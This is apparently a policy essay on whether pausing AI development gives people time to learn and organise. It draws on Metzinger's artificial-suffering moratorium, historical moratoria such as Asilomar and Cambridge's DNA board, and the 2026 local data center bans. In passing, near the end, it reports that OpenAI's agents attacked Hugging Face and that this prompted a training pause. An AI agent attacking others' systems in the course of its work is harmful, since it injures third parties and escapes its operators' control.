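Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and philosophy, worries that AI will speed up engineering much more than philosophy. People would then have enormous new powers without knowing any better how to use them, which is a reason for delay that doesn't depend on the distant future. He expects this imbalance because AI learns fastest where somebody can check the answers. Engineers soon find out whether a program works, but philosophers have no comparable test and have argued about some questions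 for more than two thousand years. Dai's *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) describes philosophy as a slow but very general way of solving problems.

Slowing AI development would give philosophers more time to consider each new power that engineers produce, but a short delay won't settle much if philosophy is as slow as Dai thinks. Suppose each year of waiting in the invented case loses 2.5 and has a 1 per cent chance of settling the question. That chance is worth only 0.5, so waiting isn't worthwhile, however long the delay. It would be worthwhile if the yearly chance were above 5 per cent. Dai's argument therefore supports either a very long delay, for people who think each year of waiting loses almost nothing, or efforts to make philosophy faster. He wants researchers to study how philosophy makes progress, partly so that AI might help with it.

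### The industrial revolution and the reversal test

Matthew Barnett thinks the argument from option value proves too much. Every action is irreversible in some sense, and large changes are usually more so than small ones, so he takes the argument to be that people should generally delay large changes. He asks whether it would have been good to delay the industrial revolution, and thinks that following such a rule in the past would have held up a great deal of social, material and moral progress.

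One person replied to Barnett that delay might have been right in the eighteenth century if people could have used the extra time to learn much, but that they couldn't have. Industry turned out well overall, though nobody knew that beforehand. The reply seems a good answer to the general rule, because option value gives no reason to delay a change when people won't learn anything by waiting. Supporters of delay must also show that people today would learn more than people in 1760 would have. People today do have better instruments and far more researchers. However, what happened with industry is closer to Gans's model than to waiting, because people learned how bad factory work could be mostly from factories, and Parliament limited children's hours only after the factories had opened.

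Barnett's example also suggests that people who want to wait may simply prefer the world they know. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to check for this in *The Reversal Test* (2006). Under their test, someone who thinks that increasing something would be bad, and that decreasing it would be bad too, should explain why the present amount is about right, since people tend to favour what they are used to.

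The test is awkward for both sides. An opponent of slowing AI who also wouldn't pay to speed it up has to explain why the present pace is best, even though it depends mainly on what investors will fund and what rivals are doing. A supporter of delay can imagine a world where AI already does most of the work and someone proposes switching it off for two years so that everyone can think. If she would reject that proposal, she has to explain why she wants a two-year delay now.

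She can answer that people would already depend on the AI, so switching it off would hurt them in ways that never having had it doesn't. Bostrom and Ord accept the burdens of a transition as a legitimate reason for treating the two cases differently. She can also answer that people can still build a system later but may find it very hard to remove once they have. But she should then be able to name a finding that would persuade her to go ahead, because if none would, she doesn't want the delay in order to learn.

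### When judgement gets worse

A delay can also make people's moral judgement worse. Someone who grows up with AI making most of her decisions may approve of the arrangement partly because she is used to it. The companies that profit from today's systems can use a delay to win public support. As more jobs and pensions come to depend on those companies, fewer people will want to hear that the companies are heading in the wrong direction.

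Suppose that in the invented case people always reach a firm conclusion during the delay but are right only 60 per cent of the time. They decide to build half the time and gain 20 on average when they do, which is an average gain of 10 overall. Subtracting the 5 lost by waiting, the delay is worth 5. If they are right 55 per cent of the time, the delay is worth nothing, and below 55 per cent they would have done better not to wait. So the delay has to make people's opinions more accurate, and agreement alone doesn't show that it has.

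### A moratorium on artificial suffering

The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposes a delay almost entirely so that people can learn. *Artificial Suffering* (Metzinger, 2021) calls for a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. Metzinger fears that conscious machines could suffer, and that they could one day far outnumber people. He argues that nobody should risk a huge and irrevocable increase in suffering without very good reasons. There is no good theory of consciousness or of suffering, so nobody can calculate this risk, and he thinks that makes a risk of this size wrong to take.

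Metzinger's proposal meets all three of the OECD's conditions because people are uncertain, the mistake might be permanent, and he wants a research programme to run during the ban. Governments could lift the ban before 2050 or extend it, depending on what the researchers found. He has also tried to make the question of whether a system can suffer answerable. He proposes that it can suffer only if it is conscious, has a conscious model of itself, can be in states it wants to escape, and can't recognise those states as products of its own modelling. If Metzinger is right, engineers could prevent suffering by reliably preventing any one of these conditions.

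He admits that the necessary research might produce the first suffering machine, and that malicious people could misuse a good theory of suffering. So Gans's advice to learn by using is hard to follow here, because the trial could cause the harm people want to avoid.

In *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024), Roman Krzanowski, a philosopher in Krakow, rejects the whole argument. He thinks Metzinger makes a category error by reasoning from animals that exist and suffer to machines that are only imaginary. In his view, such speculation can't justify a ban, although he agrees with it as a general warning against uncontrolled AI development. Krzanowski misreads Metzinger as claiming that every conscious machine would suffer, when Metzinger describes conscious machines that wouldn't. A precaution also doesn't require proof that the harm will happen. But Krzanowski is right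 to ask how likely the harm is, because if a bare possibility were enough, we could justify banning almost anything.

In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 researchers, forecasters and other specialists about digital minds, meaning computer systems that have experiences, for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). The median respondent saw a 20 per cent chance that somebody would create a digital mind by 2030 and a 50 per cent chance by 2050. The survey also asked them to rate a moratorium until 2040, leaving aside whether it was feasible, on a scale from 1 (definitely bad) to 7 (definitely good). The median answer was 5, and 8 of the 65 who answered thought it would be bad. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably includes too many people who think digital minds are likely or important.

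Survey respondents who supported the ban wanted time to understand consciousness, design happier minds and prepare institutions. They thought the delay would sacrifice few of AI's benefits, because AI without experiences could still provide most of them. Opponents feared an overhang, with vast numbers of digital minds appearing soon after the ban ended. They also thought people would lose the chance to learn from a few early minds while the stakes were low. Others worried that the work would go underground or that the ban would become permanent, which would be a great loss if digital minds turned out to have good lives. Respondents disagreed about whether those lives would be good, though they leaned slightly towards thinking they would be.

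The years since 2021 give some idea of how fast people are learning, although there has been no ban. Metzinger (2025), in *Applied ethics*, writes that there is still no widely accepted theory of consciousness, and no full agreement on methods or on what a theory should explain. People do take the question more seriously. He recalls that experts and industry lobbyists dismissed it in 2019, and says it is now widely discussed. His earlier paper reports that a European Commission expert group he belonged to deleted artificial suffering and two other long-term risks from its final documents. He mainly blames lobbyists who saw the topic as a threat to their marketing.

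He also thinks public judgement may be getting worse. The most immediate danger he now sees is that more and more people will falsely believe that machines are conscious, and he suggests forbidding chatbots to call themselves "I". A moratorium wouldn't stop this belief from spreading, because people could form it while talking to systems already in use.

In *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions*, Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues (2024) recommend that researchers pause only deliberate attempts to build conscious AI until the risks and benefits are clearer, and work on tests for consciousness in the meantime. Better tests would help avoid what they consider the worst mistake, treating conscious AI as if it felt nothing, and the next worst, believing that unconscious AI is conscious.

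The two proposals would stop very different amounts of work. Few laboratories set out to create consciousness, so a ban on doing it deliberately would stop little work and might be worthwhile even if people learned slowly. Metzinger's ban also covers anyone who knowingly risks creating it. A developer who accepted the survey's 20 per cent chance of conscious AI by 2030 could hardly deny knowingly taking that risk when training frontier models, so his ban might amount to a pause on most advanced AI until 2050. It would then delay the same medical and other benefits as a general pause, and researchers would have to learn much more about consciousness by 2050 to justify it.

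## What earlier moratoria did for public organising

Earlier pauses on technologies provide some evidence on whether the translator's union would make good use of a two-year delay. In most of the cases below, campaigners were already at work when the pause began, and they caused several of the pauses. Their achievements depended a good deal on whether anyone had to listen to them and on how the pause was supposed to end.

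In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for an American bioethics commission, Cook-Deegan distinguishes a real moratorium, in which people stop until they have settled something, from a so-called moratorium that is "a ban I don't want to call a ban". His classic example of a real moratorium is the one biologists imposed on themselves in 1974.

### Seven months among scientists

In July 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different organisms. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, one type gave bacteria antibiotic resistance they didn't already have, and the other linked genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. Most other work could continue.

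The pause ended seven months later at Asilomar, a conference center on the Californian coast. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that Berg drew up the final list of about 150 participants, nearly all molecular biologists. Sixteen journalists could attend if they filed nothing until the conference was over, and a few lawyers warned the scientists that the public would insist on a say.

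On the third day someone handed round an open letter in which Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, asked for the moratorium to continue until the public could take part in the decision. The participants never formally discussed the letter. The next morning they agreed that work should resume with safeguards, and only four or five voted against the final statement. A committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, adopted the statement as interim rules a day later.

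*Trust in Science*, an article on gene editing, quotes Berg as explaining that the scientists "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". So they used the pause partly to settle the matter before the public could. The pause worked quite well as a safety measure. Scientists all over the world stopped, agreed on precautions and kept most of them until the end of 1978, when the NIH relaxed its rules. But the public had no part in the decision, so the pause would not have resolved a resident's objection that nobody had asked her.

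People did learn from the moratorium that there was something to worry about. Years later, when a company wanted to open a laboratory in Somerville, Massachusetts, a local politician asked its scientists how his neighbours were supposed to feel about work that had frightened experts. Members of Congress had by then introduced more than a dozen bills to regulate the research, according to Cook-Deegan, but none led to federal rules.

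### The citizens' board in Cambridge

Cambridge, Massachusetts, held its own moratorium in 1976, which also lasted about seven months. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler 2025) traces it to Harvard's plan to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA work at P3, the second strictest of four containment levels. Harvard announced a public meeting in the classified advertisements of a local paper. The notice mentioned renovation and "animal cells, tumors, viruses, and plasmids" but not recombinant DNA, and hardly anyone came.

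Some of Harvard's own biologists objected to the plan. Science for the People, which grew out of the protests against the Vietnam War, surveyed 150 technicians, students and other workers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) about safety. Worried scientists invited a city councillor to watch Harvard's internal review. On 8 June a weekly newspaper put the dispute on its cover, and one of the mayor's secretaries noticed. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had clashed with Harvard for years, called a hearing for 23 June. People picketed city hall with signs reading "No Recombination Without Representation", as Cambridge Day recalled this June.

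On 7 July the council voted five to four for a three-month moratorium. According to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, it covered only experiments that needed the two strictest levels of containment. The opponents had campaigned for less than five months, with no pause in effect, before they won this one.

The council also set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board to judge the danger to residents. Its eight members included a nun who worked as a nurse, a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company, a physician and a former mayor. They met twice a week for about four months and heard both sides, like a jury. They wanted scientists to show beyond reasonable doubt that the research was safe for the city. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that the council extended the moratorium by another three months while the board worked. When the board presented its findings in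 January 1977, Vellucci asked for 90 more days. Dalton's *DNA, Eventually* reports that he got 30.

The board decided that the research could go ahead on stricter terms than the NIH required. The city then passed an ordinance that banned work at the highest containment level and created a permanent committee to oversee the laboratories. The city's health commissioner knew of no other place in the world with such prohibitions. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT who had helped organise Asilomar, complained that he could no longer do experiments that the NIH allowed.

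This is probably the best evidence that ordinary people can use a short pause to learn about a difficult technology and set terms for it, though it also suggests that they had to leave some questions out. The board wrote that the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering were "beyond the scope of our charge". It didn't consider whether people should redesign living things, or who should own the results. The residents beside the planned data center would have liked this board because it insisted that decisions about the technology shouldn't stay within the scientific establishment, but it wouldn't have taken up the translator's question.

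The pause also disrupted research fairly little, since Harvard hadn't built its laboratory yet and researchers who didn't want to wait could go elsewhere. The Harvard chemist Walter Gilbert, fearing that the city's rules would delay him, took important gene-cloning experiments to a British biological warfare laboratory.

### Organising without a moratorium

Nearby neighbourhoods organised without a moratorium, which makes it harder to credit the pause with what happened in Cambridge. In early 1981 about 200 people in Somerville met to discuss a laboratory that a new company, the Genetics Institute, had proposed there. The city wouldn't issue a permit and seemed ready to consider a ban, so the company gave up on the site.

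The company next tried a site in Boston, beside the working-class neighbourhood of Mission Hill. Residents had spent most of a decade fighting hospitals and laboratories over a proposed diesel power station. They soon put out flyers in which they asked whether the DNA laboratory would be more of the same, and hundreds came to the hearings. Boston adopted rules much like those in Cambridge. The company opened its laboratory but moved to Cambridge in 1982.

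In these places the permit requirement acted partly as a pause. The company couldn't start until officials decided, so residents had time to meet and something definite to ask for. Mission Hill also had people who already knew how to get a large crowd to a meeting. A national halt to AI training would give opponents much more time, but it might not give any particular neighbourhood a decision to influence.

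### After the ordinance

Cambridge's new committee began with some energy. *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals* (Dahl, 1977) reported that in December 1977 the committee was taking advice from members of the old board, who wanted it to review the research broadly. By the spring of 1979 it had lost so many members that its chair warned it would soon be unable to enforce anything. The council had also repealed the DNA rules by accident in 1978, a mistake discovered in 1980 when the biotechnology company Biogen wrote to ask about opening a laboratory.

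Biogen helped to bring the rules back. It wanted to be close to Harvard and MIT, and it preferred a city that had already debated the issue to one that might start debating it after the company had paid for a building. It agreed to sterilise its waste and accept inspections, but it resisted an annual review of its permit because that would have let the city shut the plant down in any year. The council settled for annual inspections and passed the new ordinance in April 1981 by eight votes to one, with Vellucci voting against.

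When Biogen asked to expand in 1982, no residents came to object. Cambridge had lost much of its manufacturing and needed the taxes. The head of the Genetics Institute remembered Vellucci telling him privately that he would "roast" the company in public but wanted it in the city. By 2024, ninety communities around Boston had their own rules on recombinant DNA, and 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits in Cambridge.

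The citizens' work lasted partly because the industry found it useful. Investors like to know the rules before they pay for a factory. A company has much less reason to welcome a rule about who owns its product or whether it should make the product at all. If the translator's union won a law giving translators a share of the income from AI, and that law later lapsed, the union couldn't expect a company to notice and ask for the law back.

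### The test ban and the movement that faded

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in the autumn of 1958 and began to negotiate a treaty. The pause lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. The United States followed within weeks. In 1963 the three countries signed a treaty that banned tests in the air, in space and under water but allowed them underground.

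In *From Activism to Apathy*, Boyer (1984) describes the American protest movement against nuclear testing, which began before the moratorium. The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) announced itself in 1957, when people were frightened of radioactive fallout. Late in 1959, with testing stopped, 77 per cent of Americans wanted the moratorium to continue, and in May 1960 thousands attended a SANE rally in New York. After a senator accused SANE of harbouring communists, SANE expelled them and its student branch broke away. But new groups formed, and in February 1962, after testing had resumed, 5,000 students protested in Washington.

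The movement continued during and after the moratorium, perhaps because it was clear that nothing had been settled. It collapsed after the treaty. Only 25 delegates came to the Student Peace Union's convention in the spring of 1964, and the group disbanded. The share of Americans who called war the country's most urgent problem fell from 64 per cent in 1959 to 16 per cent by 1965.

Meanwhile the arms race continued. The United States carried out more tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before, though the comparison is a little unfair because the earlier period includes most of the moratorium. Both countries also kept building more destructive missiles. One arms-control specialist whom Boyer quotes called the 1963 treaty an "ecological blessing" and "an arms-control disaster".

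This is the main evidence for the idea that a partial victory can demobilise a movement, so that its supporters stop taking part while much of what they opposed continues. The treaty removed the visible part of the danger. In 1959 people had learned that their milk contained radioactive strontium. Once the tests went underground, there was less to photograph and less reason to fear the milk, although the weapons were still there.

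Boyer blames the movement's decline partly on the treaty, but also on the Vietnam War, enthusiasm for nuclear power, a reassuring theory of deterrence, and a new generation of radicals who disliked the old campaigners. The war clearly mattered. In a 1969 poll that asked for the country's two or three biggest problems, 63 per cent of people named Vietnam and 2 per cent named nuclear war. But the Student Peace Union folded almost a year before the war's major escalation in February 1965, which suggests that the treaty had already weakened the movement. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* adds that some people were exhausted after a decade of campaigning.

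On a more favourable reading of the treaty, many people had joined the movement because they didn't want fallout in their children's milk, and they got what they wanted. Others stayed active but moved to different causes. Todd Gitlin, who helped lead the students to Washington in 1962, was soon president of Students for a Democratic Society, which campaigned on poverty and later the Vietnam War. The campaigners kept their skills, but those skills did little for nuclear disarmament for more than a decade, and the movement revived only in the late 1970s.

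Something similar could happen with AI. Suppose the leading countries agreed on safeguards that kept AI agents from attacking other people's computers, and the frightening headlines stopped. Many who had supported a pause would reasonably stop campaigning. The translator would have lost most of her allies, though the same companies would still own the systems.

### How a pause is supposed to end

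New York's pause on fracking best fits the hopes of AI's critics. Fracking means forcing water, sand and chemicals into rock at high pressure to release gas or oil. In July 2008 Governor David Paterson ordered a new environmental review of large-scale fracking for gas. The state issued no permits for it during the review, which took more than six years.

During New York's fracking moratorium, opponents packed hearings, lobbied the governor and persuaded many towns to ban drilling. In June 2014 the state's highest court ruled that towns could use their zoning laws to do this. That December Governor Andrew Cuomo's administration announced a statewide ban, after his health commissioner concluded that nobody had shown large-scale fracking to be safe. The legislature wrote the ban into law in 2020.

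Because the pause had no end date, the companies couldn't wait for it to run out, and every month of it helped the opponents. The opponents were also lucky that gas prices fell sharply after 2008, which left the industry with less to gain from fighting. Pennsylvania, just across the border, allowed fracking throughout, so New Yorkers could see its effects there. A worldwide pause on AI would leave people no such place to observe.

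The American pause on gain-of-function research was also tied to a review. In October 2014 the government stopped funding new experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious. Scientists had argued over this work for years, and the debate during the pause was mostly among experts. In December 2017 the government adopted a new procedure for approving such experiments and resumed funding. No significant public campaign developed during the pause. Most people first heard of gain-of-function research during the Covid pandemic, when no general pause was in force.

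A California law in force from January 2020 barred police from using face recognition with their body cameras for three years. Civil liberties groups had campaigned for the law, and to keep it they needed to win an extension before the end of 2022. Legislators didn't extend it, so it lapsed without supporters of face recognition having to win a vote.

Virginia made its restriction harder to end. From July 2021, local police couldn't use face recognition unless the legislature specifically allowed it, so supporters of the technology had to pass a law. This helped opponents only briefly, because supporters had the votes the next year. Their law set some limits on police use and a minimum standard of accuracy.

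A condition for lifting a moratorium can also fail because the body responsible for meeting it closes. In the 1970s, American regulations barred federal funding for research on in vitro fertilisation unless an Ethics Advisory Board had reviewed it. The board lost its budget to a new presidential commission and closed in 1980, and no later administration replaced it. The government didn't regain the power to fund this work until 1993. By Cook-Deegan's account, the research continued in private clinics, where officials had given up funding, their most direct means of influencing it. For thirteen years, the public therefore had less control over the research than if the government had funded it.

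### What the cases have in common

| Case | Who called the pause | Length | Who used the time | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Recombinant DNA, worldwide** | A committee of scientists | 7 months, 1974–75 | Invited scientists | Research resumed under rules they had drafted |
| **Recombinant DNA, Cambridge** | City council | About 7 months, 1976–77 | A board of residents | Research resumed on stricter terms; oversight soon lapsed, then revived |
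| **Nuclear tests** | Three governments | Almost 3 years, 1958–61 | Negotiators and protesters | Tests resumed; a partial ban in 1963; the movement faded |
| **Federal money for in vitro fertilisation research** | Nobody deliberately | About 13 years, 1980–93 | Private clinics | Congress restored the power to fund it |
| **Fracking, New York** | The governor | Over 6 years, 2008–14 | Local campaigners and health officials | A permanent ban |
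| **Gain-of-function research** | The White House | About 3 years, 2014–17 | Mostly experts | Funding resumed with a new review |
| **Face recognition on body cameras, California** | State legislature | 3 years, 2020–22 | Nobody won an extension | The ban lapsed |
| **Face recognition by local police, Virginia** | State legislature | 1 year, 2021–22 | Supporters of police use | The legislature allowed it, with limits |

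The two pauses on recombinant DNA were equally long and concerned the same technique, yet they produced different rules. The main difference was who took part. The Cambridge council had asked residents to recommend terms, while participants at Asilomar did not discuss a letter asking for public participation. A forum like the one in Cambridge seems to let the public use the time a pause provides to gain influence, but only over the questions the forum is allowed to consider. Anyone who wants to use a pause to settle what AI is for should probably get that question written into the forum's instructions before it first meets.

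No pause in the table created a large public movement where there wasn't one already. Cambridge already had Science for the People and a combative mayor, and the test ban had SANE. Opposition to fracking grew a great deal during the New York review, but in towns that gas companies were already approaching. The gain-of-function pause lasted three years, and the public barely noticed it. So a pause looks more useful to a union that already has members than to people who hope to form a group during it.

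How a pause ends matters most when its supporters are likely to be tired or distracted by then. Inaction hurt California's campaigners but helped New York's. Virginia's case suggests that a good condition for lifting a pause can't replace votes, and the in vitro fertilisation case suggests that a condition nobody can meet may shift the work to people the public can't influence.

The evidence that partial wins demobilise movements is weaker. The test ban treaty fits, and so does Cambridge, where within two years of the ordinance the committee could barely find members. But other factors were also at work in both cases, and people who had got most of what they wanted had little reason to keep attending meetings. The danger seems greatest when a movement contains people with different complaints and the settlement satisfies only the larger group. The opponents of AI's present course fit this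 description rather well, since many more of them talk about safety than about ownership. They could protect themselves by agreeing beforehand to reject any settlement that answers only one complaint, but this would work only if the larger group were committed to it.

Eight cases can't establish much, and these were chosen because they are well known. Pauses that nobody fought over left fewer records. We also can't know whether Cambridge would have passed its ordinance without the 1976 moratorium. None of the cases involved a technology with both the speed and the funding of AI. Recombinant DNA was mostly a university technique when Cambridge paused it, and companies took it up later. A citizens' board that spent seven months studying AI might report on systems that developers had already replaced. A board judging a single data center would have an easier job, because the building stays where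 it is and the company needs a permit. The local data center moratoria of 2025 and 2026 are therefore AI's closest parallel to Cambridge so far.

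## Whether people are organising now, and with what effect

Sunbury is a city of fewer than 9,000 people near Columbus, Ohio. In November 2024 it announced that Amazon planned to build a data center campus there for at least $2 billion. The council had rezoned the land for industry six months earlier, after two public hearings and five public meetings, so residents had their formal chance to object before the city announced the project.

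In February 2026 the City of Sunbury answered residents' questions about a proposed Amazon data center in *Data Center Development in Sunbury, Ohio*. Amazon owned the land and could build on it if it followed the rules, so officials would mostly be checking its plans, not deciding whether to accept them. The city had offered to exempt the company from most property tax on the project for 30 years, and Amazon had promised at least 50 full-time jobs. But Amazon wouldn't go ahead without an agreement with the city over new roads, water lines and sewers.

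Residents packed meetings in February and March, according to the local news site 1808Delaware, and on 25 March the mayor signalled that he wanted a pause. On 15 April the council voted 6–0 for a moratorium until 31 January 2027. Until then the city would not rezone land for data centers, issue zoning certificates for them or negotiate agreements with their developers.

Some residents thought this was too little. WOSU's *Sunbury City Council passes moratorium on data centers* (2026) quotes Annette McMurry, who wanted the project stopped altogether and asked why the city should waste money studying it. Francesca Parker asked who the outside experts were and what connections they had to the development industry. She said that if the council couldn't answer, the moratorium was only "a management strategy".

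Opponents then petitioned to amend the city's charter to ban building data centers that draw more than 25 megawatts. On 3 November more than 78 per cent of voters approved the ban, according to Common Dreams' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping*. Amazon said it was disappointed, but the ban may not stop its project. The Columbus Focal's *Sunbury Voters' Data Center Ban Leaves Amazon Project in Limbo* (2026) reports that in mid-November the city's lawyers were still working out how the ban affected the project, which had been announced two years earlier.

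### What the moratorium contributed

Opponents were already filling meetings before the moratorium. The moratorium stopped negotiation over the agreement that Amazon needed, and the city had still not signed it when residents voted in November. The moratorium probably didn't delay construction, because Amazon had planned to begin only in 2028.

Trey Dockendorf, who helped organise the campaign, argues that the ban should therefore halt the project. The city's earlier statement that Amazon already had a right to build weakens his argument. If he is right, the moratorium was very valuable, because it kept the decision open until residents could make it themselves. However, nobody knows whether the council would have signed by November without it.

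Trenton, in southwest Ohio, had no moratorium, but in July its residents submitted more than 450 signatures for a similar ban. WVXU's *Why did Trenton Council reject a ballot petition to ban data centers?* (2026) explains that the council rejected the petition because of a dispute over one word in the city's charter, which required signatures from 10 per cent of "electors". The residents had 336 valid signatures. They needed 128 if "electors" meant people who had voted in the last city election, but 820 if it meant all registered voters. The ban eventually reached the ballot and passed with 80 per cent of the vote.

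By then the property company Prologis had begun preparing the site for a 250-megawatt data center in Trenton. WCPO's *Trenton voters approve Issue 17, limiting new data centers to 25 megawatts* reports that the company thinks the vote doesn't affect its project. A lawyer for the campaigners disagrees, and Ohio's courts haven't settled when a project of this size gains the right to continue under the old rules. The ban did block a much larger Amazon project planned for land that Trenton wanted to annex. So a pause may matter more for keeping projects undecided until people vote than for helping campaigners win the vote.

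A pause can also be expensive if it comes late. In Urbana, another Ohio city, the council changed its zoning rules and paused data centers for 12 months after the developer Thor Equities proposed a site plan. Thor sued. According to WYSO's *Across Southwest Ohio, voters pushed back against data centers* (2026), the city could owe more than $100 million in damages if it keeps fighting the lawsuit, while Thor offers to pay the city $50 million if it allows the data center. Urbana's voters approved a ban by a wide margin, and the council still has to decide whether to settle.

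### Forty out of forty-one

News reports gave different totals for the national vote. Common Dreams wrote that communities passed 43 of 44 initiatives to ban or pause construction. In *Voters favored limiting data center development*, Bonatesta (2026) counted 41 measures for Ballotpedia, a nonprofit that tracks American elections, and found that voters favoured limits in 40. Her count is more useful because it also separates the measures by type.

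| What voters did on 3 November | Measures |
|---|---|
| Approved full or partial bans | 17 |
| Approved six-month moratoria | 3 |
| Approved zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 |
| Approved non-binding statements against data centers | 2 |
| Defeated rezonings and other measures that would have helped developers | 6 |
| Defeated non-binding statements in favour of data centers | 7 |
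| Defeated a review requirement for large developments | 1 |

Only the last of these, in Harwood, North Dakota, favoured the industry. But just 20 of the 41 results banned or paused anything, and nine were purely advisory. Voters had also backed limits in all six local measures earlier in the year.

Some of the difference between the totals comes from Maine, where Common Dreams (2026) lists eight town measures and Ballotpedia lists four. In April, Maine's legislature passed a bill to stop permits for data centers of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. At least 21 municipalities had passed similar restrictions by the November election. By Ballotpedia's count, voters then added three six-month moratoria and one partial ban.

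The veto left opponents in Maine with more work, because they had to persuade one town after another, but it also meant they didn't have to depend on one governor. A developer can still look for a town that hasn't acted, and a six-month moratorium gives a town very little time to write permanent rules. Elsewhere, Cleveland's three-month pause could be extended by up to three months, and Lexington, Kentucky, extended a pause that began in June 2026 until October 2027.

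Winning a vote doesn't guarantee that officials will act on it. Residents of Sprigg Township, Ohio, voted on 3 November to give the township power over zoning. DeLancey (2026), in *Adams County data center moratorium hits trustee roadblock during raucous meeting*, reports that on 30 November the trustees declined residents' request to use this power for a data center moratorium.

### Whether opposition redirects AI or moves buildings

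None of this had slowed the industry much by the summer. American data center capacity under construction grew by 48 per cent between December 2025 and June 2026, according to figures in a Reuters report published by CNA (2026) before the election. An analyst told Reuters that developers facing restrictions in Ohio would probably take their projects elsewhere. Amazon had considered sites in Indiana, Virginia and Minnesota before it chose Sunbury, so it has already identified possible alternatives.

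The 48 per cent figure doesn't show that opposition fails. The count ended in June, before most of the votes, and many of the projects counted got their permits before opponents had organised. Capacity under construction can also rise because buildings take longer to finish, for instance while developers wait for grid connections. Still, the figure gives little sign of a shortage of towns willing to host these projects.

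If developers want to build 20 data centers and 100 towns have suitable land, they can build all 20 until the 81st town refuses. Earlier refusals may delay them or push them to worse sites, but won't reduce the number they build. A state can do much more because it can close off many sites at once. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* reports, citing Reuters, that Democrats who campaigned partly on a data center moratorium won the governorships of Texas and Georgia. Texas accounts for about a quarter of the American capacity due to open by 2030. Amy Acton, Ohio's governor-elect, also supports a conditional statewide moratorium. But governors usually need the legislature to agree, and even if a moratorium passed, developers could look abroad.

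Relocation would satisfy the residents who object to the data center beside their town, because they wanted the right to refuse it. But if well-organised towns turn projects away, the projects may go to poorer towns that are less able to refuse. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) traces much of today's opposition to Black-led groups in Memphis that challenged a data center owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, and notes that developers more often choose communities of color.

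Relocation doesn't help the translator, because a model running in Indiana can replace her as easily as one running in Ohio. None of the 27 measures voters approved sets conditions on what companies may do with AI, and most campaigners didn't want such conditions. Barry Blankenship, who led the campaign in Trenton, told WVXU in July that he wanted the ban "because of its location, not about what it is". Angela Huffman, an organiser in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, says she doesn't oppose AI in general. People mostly worried about electricity bills, water, noise and secretive officials.

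Local bans could even help the companies that already own data centers. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), an article by lawyers in The National Law Review, points out that fully permitted capacity seems to be gaining value because new limits protect its owners from competition. This is a concern for anyone who fears that a few companies will own AI, since limiting new data centers without changing who owns the existing ones may strengthen the present owners.

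The votes may still redirect AI indirectly. Candidates have seen that opposing data centers can win elections, and people who met campaigning over a substation may later campaign about jobs. The industry has also begun to offer terms. WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* reports that after the vote an industry group announced a voluntary pledge on transparency, community investment, power and water. The pledge concerns how companies build data centers and does not address work like the translator's.

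### Protest groups

Groups that object to AI development itself have brought out far fewer people than opposition to data centers has. In the city of Pataskala, Ohio, 5,418 people voted for the data center ban. Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in the Netherlands in 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4. In June 2025 the group drew dozens of people to Google DeepMind's London office, where they accused Google of breaking a promise about safety reports.

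Turnout isn't a fair measure of influence, though. Two months after the London protest, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, organised by PauseAI, that made the same complaint. Pull the Plug, which marched with PauseAI in London, wants citizens' assemblies with binding powers, and a few hundred persistent people could do a lot to get that idea before parliament. But if a government had to choose between a protest group's demands and an industry's, it would notice that thousands of people had voted in one small city, many more than had joined the protest.

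It would help to know whether people join because a pause gives them time or because something frightens them. PauseAI had already grown before any leading developer announced a pause, and the data center campaigns had already begun. In early April 2026, Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* listed five local measures, a small fraction of the year's eventual total. Trenton's residents submitted their petition on 8 July and Urbana's on 14 July, before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face and before it announced its August pause. Neither event can explain these campaigns, which people organised because a company wanted to build something near them.

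The pauses of 2026 can't show which of the two explanations for the protest groups is right. OpenAI paused training because of the Hugging Face attack, so anyone who joined a group that August might have been reacting to the attack, the pause or both. A pause that followed no alarming news would be a better test, but companies have had little reason to announce one.

### What the polls asked

Polls find broad opposition to data centers, but they ask different questions.

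- Gallup asked in spring 2026 about building AI data centers in people's own area, and most Americans were opposed.
- An August survey by Heatmap, a climate news site, found 75 per cent opposed to data center development in their communities, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).
- In October, Bowling Green State University asked Ohioans about a temporary ban on new data center construction, and 71 per cent were in favour. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, reports the result.
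- NBC's exit poll on 3 November asked how much AI and data centers had mattered to people's votes for Congress. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports that 56 per cent called them a crucial or major factor.

The first two results are poor evidence that people want less AI, because a person can oppose a data center in her own town and be happy for another town to have it. The Ohio result is better evidence of support for delay, because the ban would cover the whole state, but the ban still concerns only construction. The exit poll combined two subjects and asked only how important they were, so a voter who wanted more data centers could have given the same answer as one who wanted them banned. In Wisconsin, a Marquette University poll found strong opposition to data centers, but voters ranked the issue below the cost of living, immigration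 and the economy.

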